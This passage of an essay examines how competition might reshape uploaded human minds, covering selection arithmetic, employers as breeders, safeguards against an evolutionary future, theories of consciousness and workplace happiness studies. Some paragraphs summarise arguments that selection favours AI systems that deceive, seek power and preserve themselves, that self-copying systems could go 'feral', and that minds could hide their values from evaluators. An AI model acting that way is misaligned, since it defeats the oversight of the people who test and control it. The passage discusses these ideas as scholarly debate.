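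She would have little to save anyway. Suppose the lawyer earns $5,100 a year and her hardware costs $5,000. If she saved the remaining $100 each year at 5% interest, she would need about 81 years to build up the $100,000 that would pay for her hardware indefinitely. Returns could be far higher in an economy that doubled every few months, and she might then retire much sooner. But everyone else's investments would grow at the same rate, so her share of the total would still be tiny. If a lender had paid for her creation, the $100 might go to the lender.

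Selection for patience would therefore act mostly on whoever owned the hardware and the loans, while employers selected workers for what they could produce. This arrangement would separate three things that Carlsmith distinguishes. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents care about. Similarly, a patient investor who loved poetry could fund a billion workers who wrote none, and spend the profits on poets elsewhere. The investor's values would survive the competition, but the workers might still live much as they do in Bostrom's story of all work and no fun.

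Uploads might do better if they pooled their savings. If a million copies of the lawyer each saved $100 a year, their clan would have $100 million a year to invest, and its members would start out agreeing on what the money was for. *Long Views Are Coming* suggests that slower uploads could control long-term choices, because they would naturally take a longer view. A member running at a thousandth of human speed would experience a century as about five weeks, so she could easily wait. The fast members who earned the money would find waiting harder, and they might reasonably want some time during that century to write poems. Any time the clan gave them for this would slow its growth compared with clans that gave none.

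## How strongly and how fast selection could change emulated minds

Whether a clan whose members write poetry could survive the competition depends on how much the poetry slows its growth, how long the competition lasts, and what happens once no spare hardware is left. Most of the dispute is about which traits selection would favour. How fast selection would act gets less attention, although simple arithmetic is enough to answer much of that question.

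### What copying does to variation and inheritance

According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection requires that individuals vary, that offspring tend to resemble their parents, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that a population can meet these three conditions to different degrees. Uploads would meet two of them far better than any animal does, and the other rather badly.

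Copying would make inheritance almost perfect, since each copy would start with the original's memories, habits and values. It would also let some uploads reproduce far more than others. Few people have ever had more than a few dozen children, but an upload that doubled every three days would become about a billion uploads after 30 doublings, or 90 days.

Variation would be scarcer, because a billion copies of one lawyer would all start out the same. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects copies to diverge later, but at first they would differ only in their experiences since copying. Selection depends on variation and uses it up. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a standard result, Fisher's theorem. If offspring are exact copies, average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness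 divided by average fitness. Once every mind is equally fit, the variance is zero and average fitness stops rising.

### How quickly one type replaces another

Suppose there are L minds that spend some of their income on leisure and W minds that reinvest everything. If the two groups grow at rates a and b, then dividing one by the other gives

L(t) / W(t) = [L(0) / W(0)] × e^((a − b)t)

If p is the leisure-takers' share of the total, the same relationship can be written as

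dp/dt = (a − b) × p × (1 − p)

This is the two-group case of the equation Crawford used for the spread of values. Only the difference between the growth rates matters, so a boom or slump that affects both groups equally does not change their shares.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the groups start out equal, and that the leisure-takers spend a tenth of their income on leisure. If growth is proportional to the remaining income, the leisure-takers grow at 0.9 times their rivals' rate, and the ratio of leisure-takers to rivals falls by about 7% each time the rivals double. The leisure-takers' share would fall from 50% to 1%, a ratio of 1 to 99, after 10 × log₂(99), or about 66, doublings. If the economy doubled every three months, this would take about 17 years.

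Over 66 doublings, the rivals would multiply about 10^20-fold and the leisure-takers about 10^18-fold, so the leisure-takers' share would shrink even as their number grew. But hardware or energy would run short long before then. If an upload needed 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses, all the sunlight that reaches Earth could power about 9,000 trillion uploads. A population that started at a million would reach that number after about 34 doublings, with leisure-takers still making up about 9% of it. Better hardware or expansion into space would allow more growth, but probably nowhere near 66 doublings at that pace.

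Once growth stops, a new copy can run only when another one ends, so the speed of selection depends on how often copies are replaced. Suppose employers replace every worker once a year and are 10% less likely to fill a vacancy with a leisure-taker than with a rival. Leisure-takers would fall from half the workforce to 1% in about 44 years. If minds kept their hardware for a thousand years, the same change would take 44,000 years. An employer who chose which minds to copy afresh every morning could complete 44 rounds of replacement in about six weeks. Short-lived workers would therefore face much faster selection than uploads who owned their hardware, and owners who couldn't be evicted would face almost none.

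The figure of 0.9 also applies only if minds can reinvest their whole income, which is too generous an assumption for anyone near subsistence. Suppose the uploaded contract lawyer whose hardware costs $5,000 a year earns $6,000. Spending a tenth of her income on leisure would take $600 of the $1,000 she has left to pay for new copies, so her lineage would grow at 0.4 times the rate of one that took no leisure. Her lineage would fall from half the total to 1% by the time the rival lineage had doubled about 11 times, or grown about 2,000-fold. That could easily happen before resources ran out. A taste for leisure might therefore disappear from the workforce within a few years, even though a wealthy owner could keep it almost indefinitely.

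### Choosing whom to copy

The examples so far assume that both types are already common and that neither starts with much of an advantage. An employer who could choose among a billion people would change the population far more abruptly.

Animal breeders predict the effect of such choices with the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

S is the difference between the chosen parents' average and the whole population's average. The heritability h² is the fraction of that difference that passes to the next generation, and R is the resulting change. If a farmer breeds from cows that give 10 litres more milk than average, and the heritability is 0.3, their daughters should give about 3 litres more than average. An exact copy of a mind inherits everything, including the effects of upbringing and training, so h² is close to 1. It falls short of 1 mainly because of luck, since the person with the best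 test score may partly have had a good day.

If a trait follows a bell curve, the highest of a billion people is about 6 standard deviations above the average. On a scale like IQ, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, that is a score of 190. Filling the workforce with copies of that person would raise its average by about 6 standard deviations in one step, a change that takes breeders many generations.

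Selection would also change traits the employer ignored, which is called a correlated response. Harris sets out the general form, the Price equation, in which selection changes a trait's average by the trait's covariance with relative fitness. In the simplest case, the expected change in an ignored trait is its correlation with the chosen trait multiplied by the change in the chosen trait. If interest in friendship had a correlation of −0.1 with productivity, choosing the best of a billion would lower interest in friendship by about 0.6 standard deviations. A person in the middle of the population would drop to about the 27th percentile, a noticeable loss but far less extreme than that of Bostrom's workers, who want only to improve the eighth decimal place.

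With a correlation this weak, any one person's interest in friendship would be mostly chance. The most productive person would have about a 27% chance of being more interested in friendship than average, and if employers copied only her, every emulation would have her personality. Copying the thousand most productive people, which is closer to what Hanson expects, would make the outcome more predictable. Their interest in friendship would average about 0.5 standard deviations below the population average, though around 300 of them would be above it.

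Nobody knows the real correlations, and they might be positive. If friendship helped people work, as Hanson suggests, a correlation of +0.1 would raise interest in friendship by as much as a correlation of −0.1 would lower it. It is also unclear whether productivity follows a bell curve so far from the average, or whether a correlation measured among ordinary people would hold for the most productive person.

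Employers could do much more by selecting for attitudes directly. Suppose a firm would accept only the 1% of people with the least interest in anything but work, and that this attitude has no correlation with ability. The firm would still have 10 million candidates, the best of whom would be about 5.2 standard deviations above average in ability instead of 6, so it would lose less than one standard deviation of ability by requiring an extreme attitude. It would lose even less if the attitude were common. In *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, a commenter points out that if many people would agree to low-wage copying, employers would need little selection to find them. Customers could also insist on lawyers who love poetry with just as little loss of ability, but they would need a reason other than the legal work to want this.

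All of this could happen within months of the first mass scanning. But it would only select among people who already exist, and repeating it would add little. Finding someone 12 standard deviations above average by search alone would take more than 10^32 people. Cattle breeders get past this limit because mating reshuffles genes, so a calf can combine strengths that no earlier animal had together. Uploads who only copied themselves would have no such reshuffling. To go beyond the range of existing humans, someone would have to edit their minds, retrain them extensively or combine parts of different ones. The pace would then depend more on neuroscience than on the speed of copying.

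### What would slow selection down

Bostrom accepts that uploads could avoid random mutation almost completely. An operator could check several times that a copy was identical to the original before running it. Designers could also encrypt the controls of a self-copying machine so that nearly any random change would destroy it. According to figures that Boudry and Friederich quote, cells make at most about one error per ten billion base pairs when they copy DNA, but evolution depends on those few errors. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses spread at different rates without evolving, because their copies do not vary.

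Bostrom nevertheless doubts that accurate copying would prevent unwanted kinds of mind from appearing. Modules from different uploads might behave unexpectedly when connected, and two enhancements that were harmless separately might be harmful together. Ordinary experience, or an idea it came across, could also turn an upload into a ruthless competitor. Preventing all of this might require banning enhancement, experiment and social change, which he thinks would be undesirable in itself. Even a ban would fail if the first uploads already included people who wanted to multiply at any cost. He argues convincingly that such minds would appear, but says less about how many there would be or how soon.

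Useful changes might be rare. Harris calculates that the number of possible programs that fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits, and nearly all of them would crash or do nothing. A random change to an uploaded brain would probably also do harm or nothing, so engineers would need some idea of which changes would help. But a failed edit would set them back only a little, because they could return to the unedited upload. In Harris's model of programs that design their own successors, fitness need not rise over time and can even fall to zero. But if fitness has a limit, and every program has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of descendants identical to itself, fitness eventually converges on the highest value that the process can reach. Exact copying would give uploads that chance. The result doesn't show how long convergence would take, or whether the fittest reachable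 mind would resemble a human one.

Selection among firms is a reason not to assume that competition would change emulated minds strongly or quickly. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* asks why the best-run companies don't take over every industry. Large differences in efficiency last for years, and badly run companies do go bankrupt, but a successful company can't copy itself exactly. A division that it spins off may lack what made the parent good, because that depended on particular people working together. According to the essay, the average corporation is probably little more efficient than one from 50 years ago, apart from gains due to new technology.

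Uploading would remove much of this obstacle, since a firm could copy its entire staff along with their working relationships. It still couldn't copy its customers or the gap in the market that it happened to fill first. It might also be hard to tell which habits led to success. The essay gives the example of running a business where the only feedback, after billions of decisions, is whether it goes bankrupt. If a clan that allowed poetry failed, poetry might not have been the cause, and selection would have to act on many such clans to separate the effect of poetry from other causes.

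Selection is also weaker where minds have slack, meaning time or money they can waste without losing their place. A trait that causes half the disadvantage takes about twice as long to disappear. If leisure slowed growth by 1% instead of 10%, the fall from 50% to 1% would take about 660 doublings. Chance matters more than selection when a disadvantage is much smaller than one divided by the number of individuals reproducing, according to a rule of thumb in population genetics. Among a trillion independent uploads, almost no difference would be that small. But if uploads prospered or failed together in about a thousand clans, a habit that slowed a clan's growth by much less than 0.1% would spread or vanish mostly by luck.

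A changing environment can protect variety too. If leisure-takers grew at 0.9 times their rivals' rate while the rivals doubled ten times, their share of the population would fall from 50% to about 33%. If new kinds of work then gave them an equal advantage for as long, their share would return to 50%. Changes in technology could similarly cancel out selection on many traits, such as a preference for working alone. This is less likely for leisure, because an hour of leisure uses hardware whatever kind of work is in demand.

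But narrow specialists could do badly in such an environment. Harris finds that a program's long-run success depends on a geometric average of its descendants' fitness over time, which is very sensitive to bad periods. Suppose a specialist lineage of uploads triples in good years but shrinks to a fifth of its size in bad ones, while a more versatile lineage grows by 10% every year. If good and bad years alternate, the specialists shrink by 40% every two years and the versatile uploads grow by 21%. Curiosity might therefore survive if it helped uploads find new work, though employers who looked only at this year's profits could discard the curious ones before the next bad year.

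### Employers as breeders

For uploads, as for AI systems, the effects of selection may depend on whether someone is doing the selecting. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions and that competition will favour the ones that deceive people, seek power and preserve themselves. Boudry and Friederich reply that his conclusion depends on selection being blind. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, but many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders did not let aggressive dogs reproduce. Animals are usually called domesticated if people control their reproduction and feral if they have escaped that control. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are still domesticated, but that systems that copied themselves without supervision would be far more dangerous.

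By this definition, an upload would be domesticated if her employer or lender decided when to copy her. But Boudry and Friederich ask whether AI systems will threaten people, and in this case the people are the ones being bred. Breeders preserve the traits they want in an animal, which may not be the traits it needs. Bryan Caplan predicts that employers would copy docile workaholics, which would be a form of domestication and is not reassuring. Boudry and Friederich also warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since people have bred dogs to fight.

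They make a more hopeful argument about markets. Competition has not made flying more dangerous, because airlines with bad safety records lose business and because regulation helped. Uploads could benefit in the same way if customers cared how they lived, or if the law protected them. But passengers have a personal interest in whether the plane crashes, whereas a client who needs a contract can get a good one from an uploaded lawyer who has no friends.

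Hendrycks thinks breeding amounts to natural selection when breeders compete, because people who have to keep up with rivals will select whatever keeps them competitive, whether or not they like it. This seems right for an employer who barely breaks even. A law firm that paid extra for lawyers who loved music would lose clients to one that didn't. The argument is less convincing for a wealthy owner, who could choose companions or artists for reasons unrelated to profit, much as people breed dogs for floppy ears.

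Uploads would also differ from AI systems in the traits they had before selection began. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI systems have been shaped by users' demands rather than a struggle for survival, and so have acquired preferences but no inherent values. Boudry and Friederich also argue that an AI system would have no reason to trick the people selecting it unless it were already selfish. Uploads would have everything that evolution gave humans, including the ability to lie to an employer about what they want. Some values might survive because uploads hid them. Hiding them would be difficult, because an employer could test thousands of copies in situations the copies believed were private. But this testing would favour the uploads that were best at hiding their values as well as those with nothing to hide.

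In two 2026 works on AI, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments, and Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* equates these with domestication and going feral. Boudry is less worried than Müller and colleagues that AI will go feral. An upload economy could easily contain both scenarios. Employers would decide which workers to copy, while uploads with their own hardware copied themselves and thieves secretly ran stolen copies. According to the research network HUN-REN, Müller and colleagues want AI reproduction to stay under complete, centralized human control. Applying that policy to uploads would mean controlling the reproduction of people.

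### Whether anything could stop it

Since Bostrom thinks it is hopeless to prevent ruthless competitors from appearing, he would change the conditions that let them succeed. For example, a government could tax the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidize minds that kept consciousness and interests of their own. In the invented example of two equal groups, the government could take 5% of the rivals' income and give it to the leisure-takers. Both groups would then grow at 0.95 times the rivals' untaxed rate, and their shares would stay the same.

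A neighbouring country without the tax would still grow at the full rate. If the two countries began at the same size, the one with the tax would fall to 1% of their combined population in about 133 doublings, so the policy would have slowed the change without stopping it. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton" could control evolution, meaning a world order with one decision-making power at the top. This could be a world government, a stable alliance or even a self-enforcing shared moral code.

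Assadi's three safeguards are a world government, strong coordination and a strong defensive advantage. He finds the evidence on all three inconclusive.

No state has ever ruled the whole world, but political units have grown from bands of foragers to superpowers, which might suggest that a world government is coming. One could emerge by agreement or by conquest. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and that a similar acceleration might raise a country's share from 15% to 95%. Uploads could cause such an acceleration. If one country's economy doubled every three months while the others stood still, its share would rise from 15% to about 98% in two years. A world government might not protect leisure and friendship. Assadi warns that it might become a tyranny, and with no outside rivals it could be very hard to remove.

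Groups can sometimes coordinate without a government over them. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by limiting licences, drawing lots for numbered fishing spots and moving to the next spot each day. They monitored each other, with no outside authority. States similarly agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Uploads might find such agreements easier to make if they could let each other inspect their minds, or jointly build machines to enforce a treaty. But inspection can fail, as in a 2015 programming contest Assadi describes, which asked entrants to hide a flaw in software for verifying nuclear disarmament. The winning program looked correct to a reader but would have counted objects with very little nuclear material as real warheads. Secret copying of uploads could be harder to detect than secret warheads, since the same computers could run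 uploads or weather forecasts.

Defenders have sometimes had a strong enough advantage to live as they liked. Foragers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life after farmers had displaced foragers on most of the mainland, partly because farmers could not reach them. The expansion of the universe may similarly isolate groups of galaxies from each other in tens of billions of years. A community of uploads that could repel any attack would still face competition if it had to sell its work to pay for hardware, so it would need its own energy and computers as well as strong defences.

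Assadi's lower bound is the product of the chances that each safeguard is missing, and it depends on how those chances affect each other. Suppose someone gives a world government a 30% chance, strong coordination a 40% chance if there is no world government, and a strong defensive advantage a 20% chance if there is neither. The probability of an evolutionary future is then at least 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34%. But the failure to form a world government might be a sign that states are bad at cooperating. If that lowered the chance of strong coordination to 20%, the bound would rise to about 45%.

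These figures leave out human extinction and a takeover by uncontrolled AI, either of which could come first. Assadi suggests multiplying by the chance that neither does, so a 20% risk that one of them comes first would reduce 45% to about 36%. The figures also treat an evolutionary future as certain if all three safeguards are missing. Someone who found the argument from patience fairly convincing might give it only a 60% chance in that case, which would lower the 36% to about 22%.

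A safeguard would also have to arrive in time. Thirteen years passed between the first scientific warning about the ozone layer, in 1974, and the treaty to protect it. If a treaty on copying took as long, employers would have chosen whom to copy many years before it came into force.

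## Whether productive minds need to be conscious

Employers can select minds only for what those minds do. Competition would therefore keep consciousness only if it affected the work, or came along with something that did. Butlin (2026), in *Consciousness and AI*, describes consciousness as what distinguishes the thoughts, emotions and sensations of waking life from the brain processes that occur without our awareness. Philosophers use "phenomenal consciousness" for how experiences feel, such as what it is like to have a headache. "Access consciousness" means that information is available for reasoning, decisions and, in humans, speech. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, note that nobody knows whether either kind can occur without the other.

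An uploaded accountant could draw on information to explain why an invoice looked suspicious, but Bostrom's fear of a society with nobody left to benefit is about felt experience. That fear raises the separate questions of whether a faithful emulation would feel anything and whether competition would preserve that feeling once people could alter minds and rent out their parts.

### Whether a faithful emulation would feel anything

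The best-known argument that a faithful upload would be conscious is in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (1995). ("Qualia" are felt qualities, such as the redness of red.) Chalmers imagines his neurons being replaced one at a time with silicon chips that respond to inputs exactly as the neurons did, so his behaviour never changes. If the all-silicon version feels nothing, his experience must have either vanished suddenly or faded gradually.

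If consciousness vanished suddenly, swapping a single neuron could switch off a whole field of experience, and swapping it back could restore it. Chalmers says no known fundamental law of nature has jumps like that. To show the problem with gradual fading, he describes Joe, who is watching a basketball game halfway through the replacement of his neurons. Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences only a tepid pink, and he complains about noise he can barely hear. His mind works as well as ever, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he feels. Chalmers thinks it far more likely that Joe's experience never faded.

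The philosopher John Searle suggested a more horrible possibility, in which the patient realizes that he is going blind and tries to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that this horror could not occur anywhere in the patient's brain, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before and Searle surely doesn't think the chips could feel it.

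Chalmers offers this as a plausibility argument rather than a proof, and a sceptic could resist it. Joe's reports come from the same pattern of activity as the silicon version's, and that pattern would produce them whatever he felt, so someone who distrusts the silicon version's reports needs a separate reason to trust Joe's. Mogensen also points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's conclusion could be true even if only neurons and similar cells can actually produce the right organization.

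An upload would probably use the same processors to update many simulated neurons in turn, as an ordinary computer would, rather than have one chip per neuron. Chalmers extends his argument to a similar case, in which tiny people replace the neurons. They gradually take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person does everything. He thinks the experience would survive as long as the records affected each other in the same pattern as the neurons had.

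Integrated information theory (IIT) implies that a mind uploaded to a digital computer would not be conscious. The theory identifies consciousness with a physical system's power to shape its own past and future states as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately, and measures this power as Φ (phi). In *Consciousness*, the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which does not bend space-time around the computer. They suspect that the physical computer would break down into many tiny units with very low Φ, because each part of a digital circuit connects to only a few others. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), the computer would probably break down this way whatever software it ran, but a silicon brain with a causal structure very like a natural one would be conscious.

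The LessWrong discussion *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* includes a common reply that a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet, but a simulated calculator really does add. The dispute is then about whether consciousness is more like wetness or addition. The gradual replacement argument doesn't settle this, because supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) already accept that consciousness can change suddenly. Tononi and Koch predict that if the traffic between the two halves of a brain slowly decreased, one mind would at some point abruptly become two.

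In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) gives a different reason for doubt, arguing that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more brain-like or lifelike. An emulation would be organized very much like a brain, but it would have no metabolism. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, replies that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems.

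Chalmers's argument gives fairly good reason to expect a faithful emulation to be conscious, though nothing close to certainty. If integrated information theory is right instead, people would lose consciousness when they uploaded, before any competition began, unless they ran on brain-like chips. Competition would then affect the choice of hardware. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an uploaded accountant costs $5,000 a year to run on ordinary computers and $5,500 on brain-like chips. If her work is identical on both, an employer has no commercial reason to pay the extra $500 to keep her conscious.

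### What evolution suggests about its usefulness

Even if emulations are conscious, Chalmers's argument does not show that they would stay conscious once people started altering them. It covers only replacements that leave a mind's organization unchanged. He accepts that experience can fade when functioning also changes, as it does when someone falls asleep.

A more relevant argument starts from the premise that consciousness evolved. Natural selection favours a trait only for its effects on what an organism does, so if it favoured consciousness, consciousness must have done something useful. Fitch and colleagues give the example of pain. An animal that felt nothing might still pull away from a fire by reflex, but if animals learn to avoid fires because pain feels bad, this animal would keep getting burned.

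They report wide agreement that consciousness makes thinking more flexible. A more specific proposal is that it supports very open-ended learning. Another is that pleasant and unpleasant feelings put different needs on a common scale, which lets a thirsty, hungry and frightened animal decide what to do next. An accountant choosing between calming an angry client and meeting a tax deadline might need something similar.

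Consciousness may never have been useful in itself. In *Consciousness at sea*, Mikhalevich (2025) says that biologists have some reason to presume that a complex and costly trait is an adaptation, but that nobody yet has independent evidence that consciousness is complex or costly. Selection may have favoured valence, the goodness or badness of mental states, with felt experience as a by-product.

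Consciousness may be a by-product that is hard to remove, like the colour of blood. Blood is red because of the haemoglobin that carries oxygen, so removing the colour would require another way to carry oxygen. If consciousness similarly comes from the processes that make a mind productive, and adds nothing to hardware costs, employers would have no reason to remove it. They would also have no reason to protect it if they found a cheaper design that did the same work without it.

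Consciousness could also be useful but replaceable. Fitch and colleagues compare studying its functions to studying the role of feathers in flight. Feathers help birds fly, but bats and helicopters fly without them. Similarly, showing that consciousness has a function in animals would not show that every productive mind needs it.

Tononi and Koch's explanation of why consciousness evolved also allows that unconscious systems could replace conscious minds. In simulations, simple artificial creatures evolved over 60,000 generations to get through mazes, and the better adapted ones had more integrated information. Tononi and Koch explain that an integrated brain can fit more functions into a limited number of parts. A network whose signals travel only forwards has no integrated information (its Φ is zero). It can produce the same outputs, at least for computations of limited length, but generally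 needs many more parts. An integrated design might therefore remain cheaper for an upload who could barely pay for her hardware.

Evolution had only neurons to work with. Schneider and Mandik, in *How Philosophy of Mind Can Shape the Future*, note that neurons peak at about 200 signals a second, roughly ten million times slower than a microprocessor, and that attention relies on slow, serial processing of about seven chunks of information. Engineers who could avoid these limits might have little use for human-style attention.

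Consciousness might even be a handicap at work. *The value of consciousness* proposes that experience first evolved to tell animals roughly how good or bad different actions were, and that it later became separated from that function in sufficiently flexible minds, which began to pursue experiences that didn't help them survive or reproduce. If this is right, being able to enjoy music gives an accountant a reason to stop checking invoices.

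### What people can do without awareness

Blindsight is striking evidence that some useful processing is unconscious. People with damage to the visual cortex may say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet still respond to things there. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey found that Helen, a monkey whose visual cortex had been surgically removed, could still use vision to guide her behaviour rather well. In *Phenomenal consciousness* (Humphrey, 2025), he treats blindsight as a model for the minds of most animals, which he thinks process information without feeling anything.

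A more familiar example is practised skill, such as riding a bicycle, which people can do without being able to explain how. Fitch and colleagues note that patients with damage to the hippocampus, who can't remember new experiences, can still learn new physical skills. Choosing between actions need not involve awareness either. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) describes how circuits deep in the brain release one action and suppress competing ones.

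We can infer little from this evidence about whether someone could do a whole job without consciousness. A patient with blindsight is otherwise conscious and understands the experimenter's instructions in the ordinary way. A patient with amnesia may be fully conscious during every practice session and forget it afterwards, so the evidence shows that people can learn without remembering the practice, not that they can learn without experiencing it. An experienced accountant may add up a column with little attention, but it does not follow that she could work out with as little attention why a client's accounts had stopped making sense.

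Tononi and Koch suggest that some performance that seems unconscious might belong to a smaller, separate consciousness in the same brain, which the speaking person is unaware of.

Existing software may be better evidence about complex work. Seth thinks AI is unlikely to become conscious on its current path. If he is right, systems that already write code and draft documents show that a good deal of skilled work doesn't require consciousness. Anyone who thinks these systems might be conscious can't draw that conclusion. Neither view shows that an unconscious version of a human mind would be cheaper to run than a conscious one.

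### Three theories and how researchers have tested them

Whether a mind made of rented modules would be conscious depends on which theory of consciousness is correct. According to global neuronal workspace theory, specialized processors work unconsciously and in parallel. As *Consciousness in the Brain* explains, information becomes conscious when attention amplifies it enough for the brain to broadcast it widely, which makes it available for speech, decisions and deliberate action. According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the mind also represents itself as being in that state. Under integrated information theory, broadcasting and self-representation matter only if they affect how physically integrated the system is.

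*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct test of the two theories so far. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance what would count as failure, and neutral teams ran the experiment. Researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 participants as they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds.

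The results challenged both theories. Supporters of IIT had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronized for as long as someone saw an image, but the researchers found no lasting synchrony. Supporters of workspace theory had predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when the image disappeared, but this was mostly missing. Another result fit IIT better. Using recordings from electrodes inside the back of the brain, a computer could tell faces from objects with over 95% accuracy for roughly as long as the image lasted. With recordings from the prefrontal cortex, accuracy was about 70%, and the signal was much briefer.

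Proponents can adapt the theories to such results. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) now say that workspace theory predicts the second burst only if the person notices the image disappear. Their planned experiments are more demanding because the researchers will interfere with the prefrontal cortex in monkeys and mice and check whether other areas still carry information about what the animal sees or hears. Another team's *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes a test of IIT's prediction that differences in the brain's wiring distort perceived space even where there is no neural activity.

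None of this is yet strong evidence about uploads. The 2025 experiment tested where in the brain conscious perception occurs, and Ferrante and colleagues say that the mathematical or computational core of either theory is difficult to test directly. A complete emulation would reproduce both the front and the back of the brain, while a network of rented modules might have neither. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige add that different theories often make predictions about the same measurements, so one result can count against several theories without deciding between them.

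The theories also differ in what they try to explain. According to *Illuminating consciousness*, workspace theory mainly explains how information becomes available, and explains less about why that should feel like anything. Humphrey thinks that animals had a global workspace long before any of them had feelings. If he is right, a network of modules could broadcast information without experiencing any of it. IIT addresses feeling directly, but it is very controversial. According to Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?*, many experts signed an open letter in 2023 saying that the theory did not qualify as scientific.

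### An accountant who rents her faculties

Suppose a conscious uploaded accountant replaces her faculties one at a time, as in Bostrom's outsourcing scenario. She begins with arithmetic, sending columns of figures to a rented module that returns the totals. She may lose her sense of when a number looks wrong, but otherwise she resembles a human with a calculator.

According to workspace theory, little has changed, because specialized processors did much of the adding unconsciously even when they were her own, and the total still reaches her workspace. According to higher-order theories, she still represents herself as seeing the total. If IIT allows her kind of hardware to be conscious, she and the module are like two people in conversation. Tononi and Koch say that such a pair has some Φ, but much less than either brain has alone, so they remain two separate minds and don't form a joint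 one.

Next she rents a language module. She still knows roughly what she wants to tell a client, but the module chooses the words. Losing speech doesn't necessarily end experience. After surgeons separate a patient's brain hemispheres, one side typically can't speak, yet careful experiments reveal what Tononi and Koch consider a second consciousness there. If she used to think mostly in words, though, she may have fewer thoughts of her own. On higher-order theories, her consciousness depends largely on whether she can represent her own mental states without language, and researchers disagree about how much self-awareness requires language.

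From this point on, her descriptions of how she feels are poor evidence, because the module writes them. If it learned its style from cheerful business emails, it might describe her as delighted with her workload when she is miserable. Chalmers could dismiss Searle's story of the trapped patient because nothing in that patient's brain had changed its function. Her case does involve such a change, so she could be unhappy and unable to say so.

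Finally, she rents a planning module that examines her goals, chooses her clients and directs the other modules. She still has perceptions, memories, likes and dislikes. If information from all the modules still reaches her, workspace theory suggests that she remains conscious, though she may no longer direct her own career.

The planning module might instead start sending information between memory, arithmetic and language without going through her. The network could then have its own workspace, and on that theory it might be conscious. It would be hard to call this new subject the accountant, especially if the same planning module also worked for a thousand others.

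Higher-order theories would instead require the network to represent its own states. A firm might well pay for a module that estimated how reliable the others were, but tracking their error rates is not obviously a form of self-awareness. Under integrated information theory, the answer would depend on the hardware and the connections. Slow links would probably leave the modules as separate systems, each with whatever consciousness its own structure supported. Very fast links might merge several of them into one mind, and the change could be as abrupt as the split Tononi and Koch predict for a divided brain.

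Outsourcing would therefore not automatically eliminate consciousness, even when it eliminated most of what the accountant used to do. The cost of running what remains is a greater danger to her. Suppose her perceptions and moods account for $2,000 of her $5,000 hardware bill, and the planning module works equally well without them. A rival who deleted their own perceptions and moods could charge up to $2,000 less. If the module served the accountant's own goals, some part of her would have to keep running to supply information about what she liked and disliked, but a module that served her employer's goals would not need that information.

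## Whether happiness, meaning and rest make workers more productive

An employer would want to know what an uploaded worker's moods contributed to her work before deleting them. Hanson thinks most human traits are useful, and workplace research tests part of that claim. Some of this research is quite good, but all of it was done on people who could not be copied, edited or restored from a backup. Even if happiness or rest makes these people more productive, an employer of uploads might find a cheaper way to get the same benefit.

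### Happier workers

The simplest evidence comes from laboratory experiments. In *Happiness and Productivity*, Oswald, Proto and Sgroi (2015) made randomly chosen people happier, for example by showing them a comedy clip, and paid them by how much work they did on tasks such as long additions. Across three kinds of experiment, the happier people were about 12% more productive. In a fourth, which examined bereavement and family illness, less happy people were also less productive. Random assignment in the first three makes them strong evidence that happiness raised productivity. But the tasks were short and simple, so the results may not apply to long-term work such as a year of drafting contracts.

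For *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?*, Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2022) surveyed telesales workers in 11 British Telecom call centres over six months. Each week they emailed 1,793 workers a question about how happy they had felt, which workers answered by clicking on one of five faces. On average, a worker's sales were only about 1.4% higher in weeks when that worker was one point happier on a scale from 0 to 10.

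That comparison could be misleading, because a busy week might both raise sales and make workers miserable. In an earlier version of the paper, Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2020) found that when workers answered twice as many calls, their happiness fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation. They therefore used the weather as a natural experiment. Gloomy weather lowered workers' moods, especially in buildings with many windows. Customers called from all over the country, so the weather outside a call centre should not have affected what its callers wanted to buy. By this method, an extra point of happiness raised sales by about 12%, or three a week on top of the usual 25.

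The true effect could be much smaller or larger, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 6 extra sales a week. A typical increase in the bad weather workers could see lowered their happiness by only about 0.2 points and their sales by 2.5%, so the estimate for a full point is an extrapolation.

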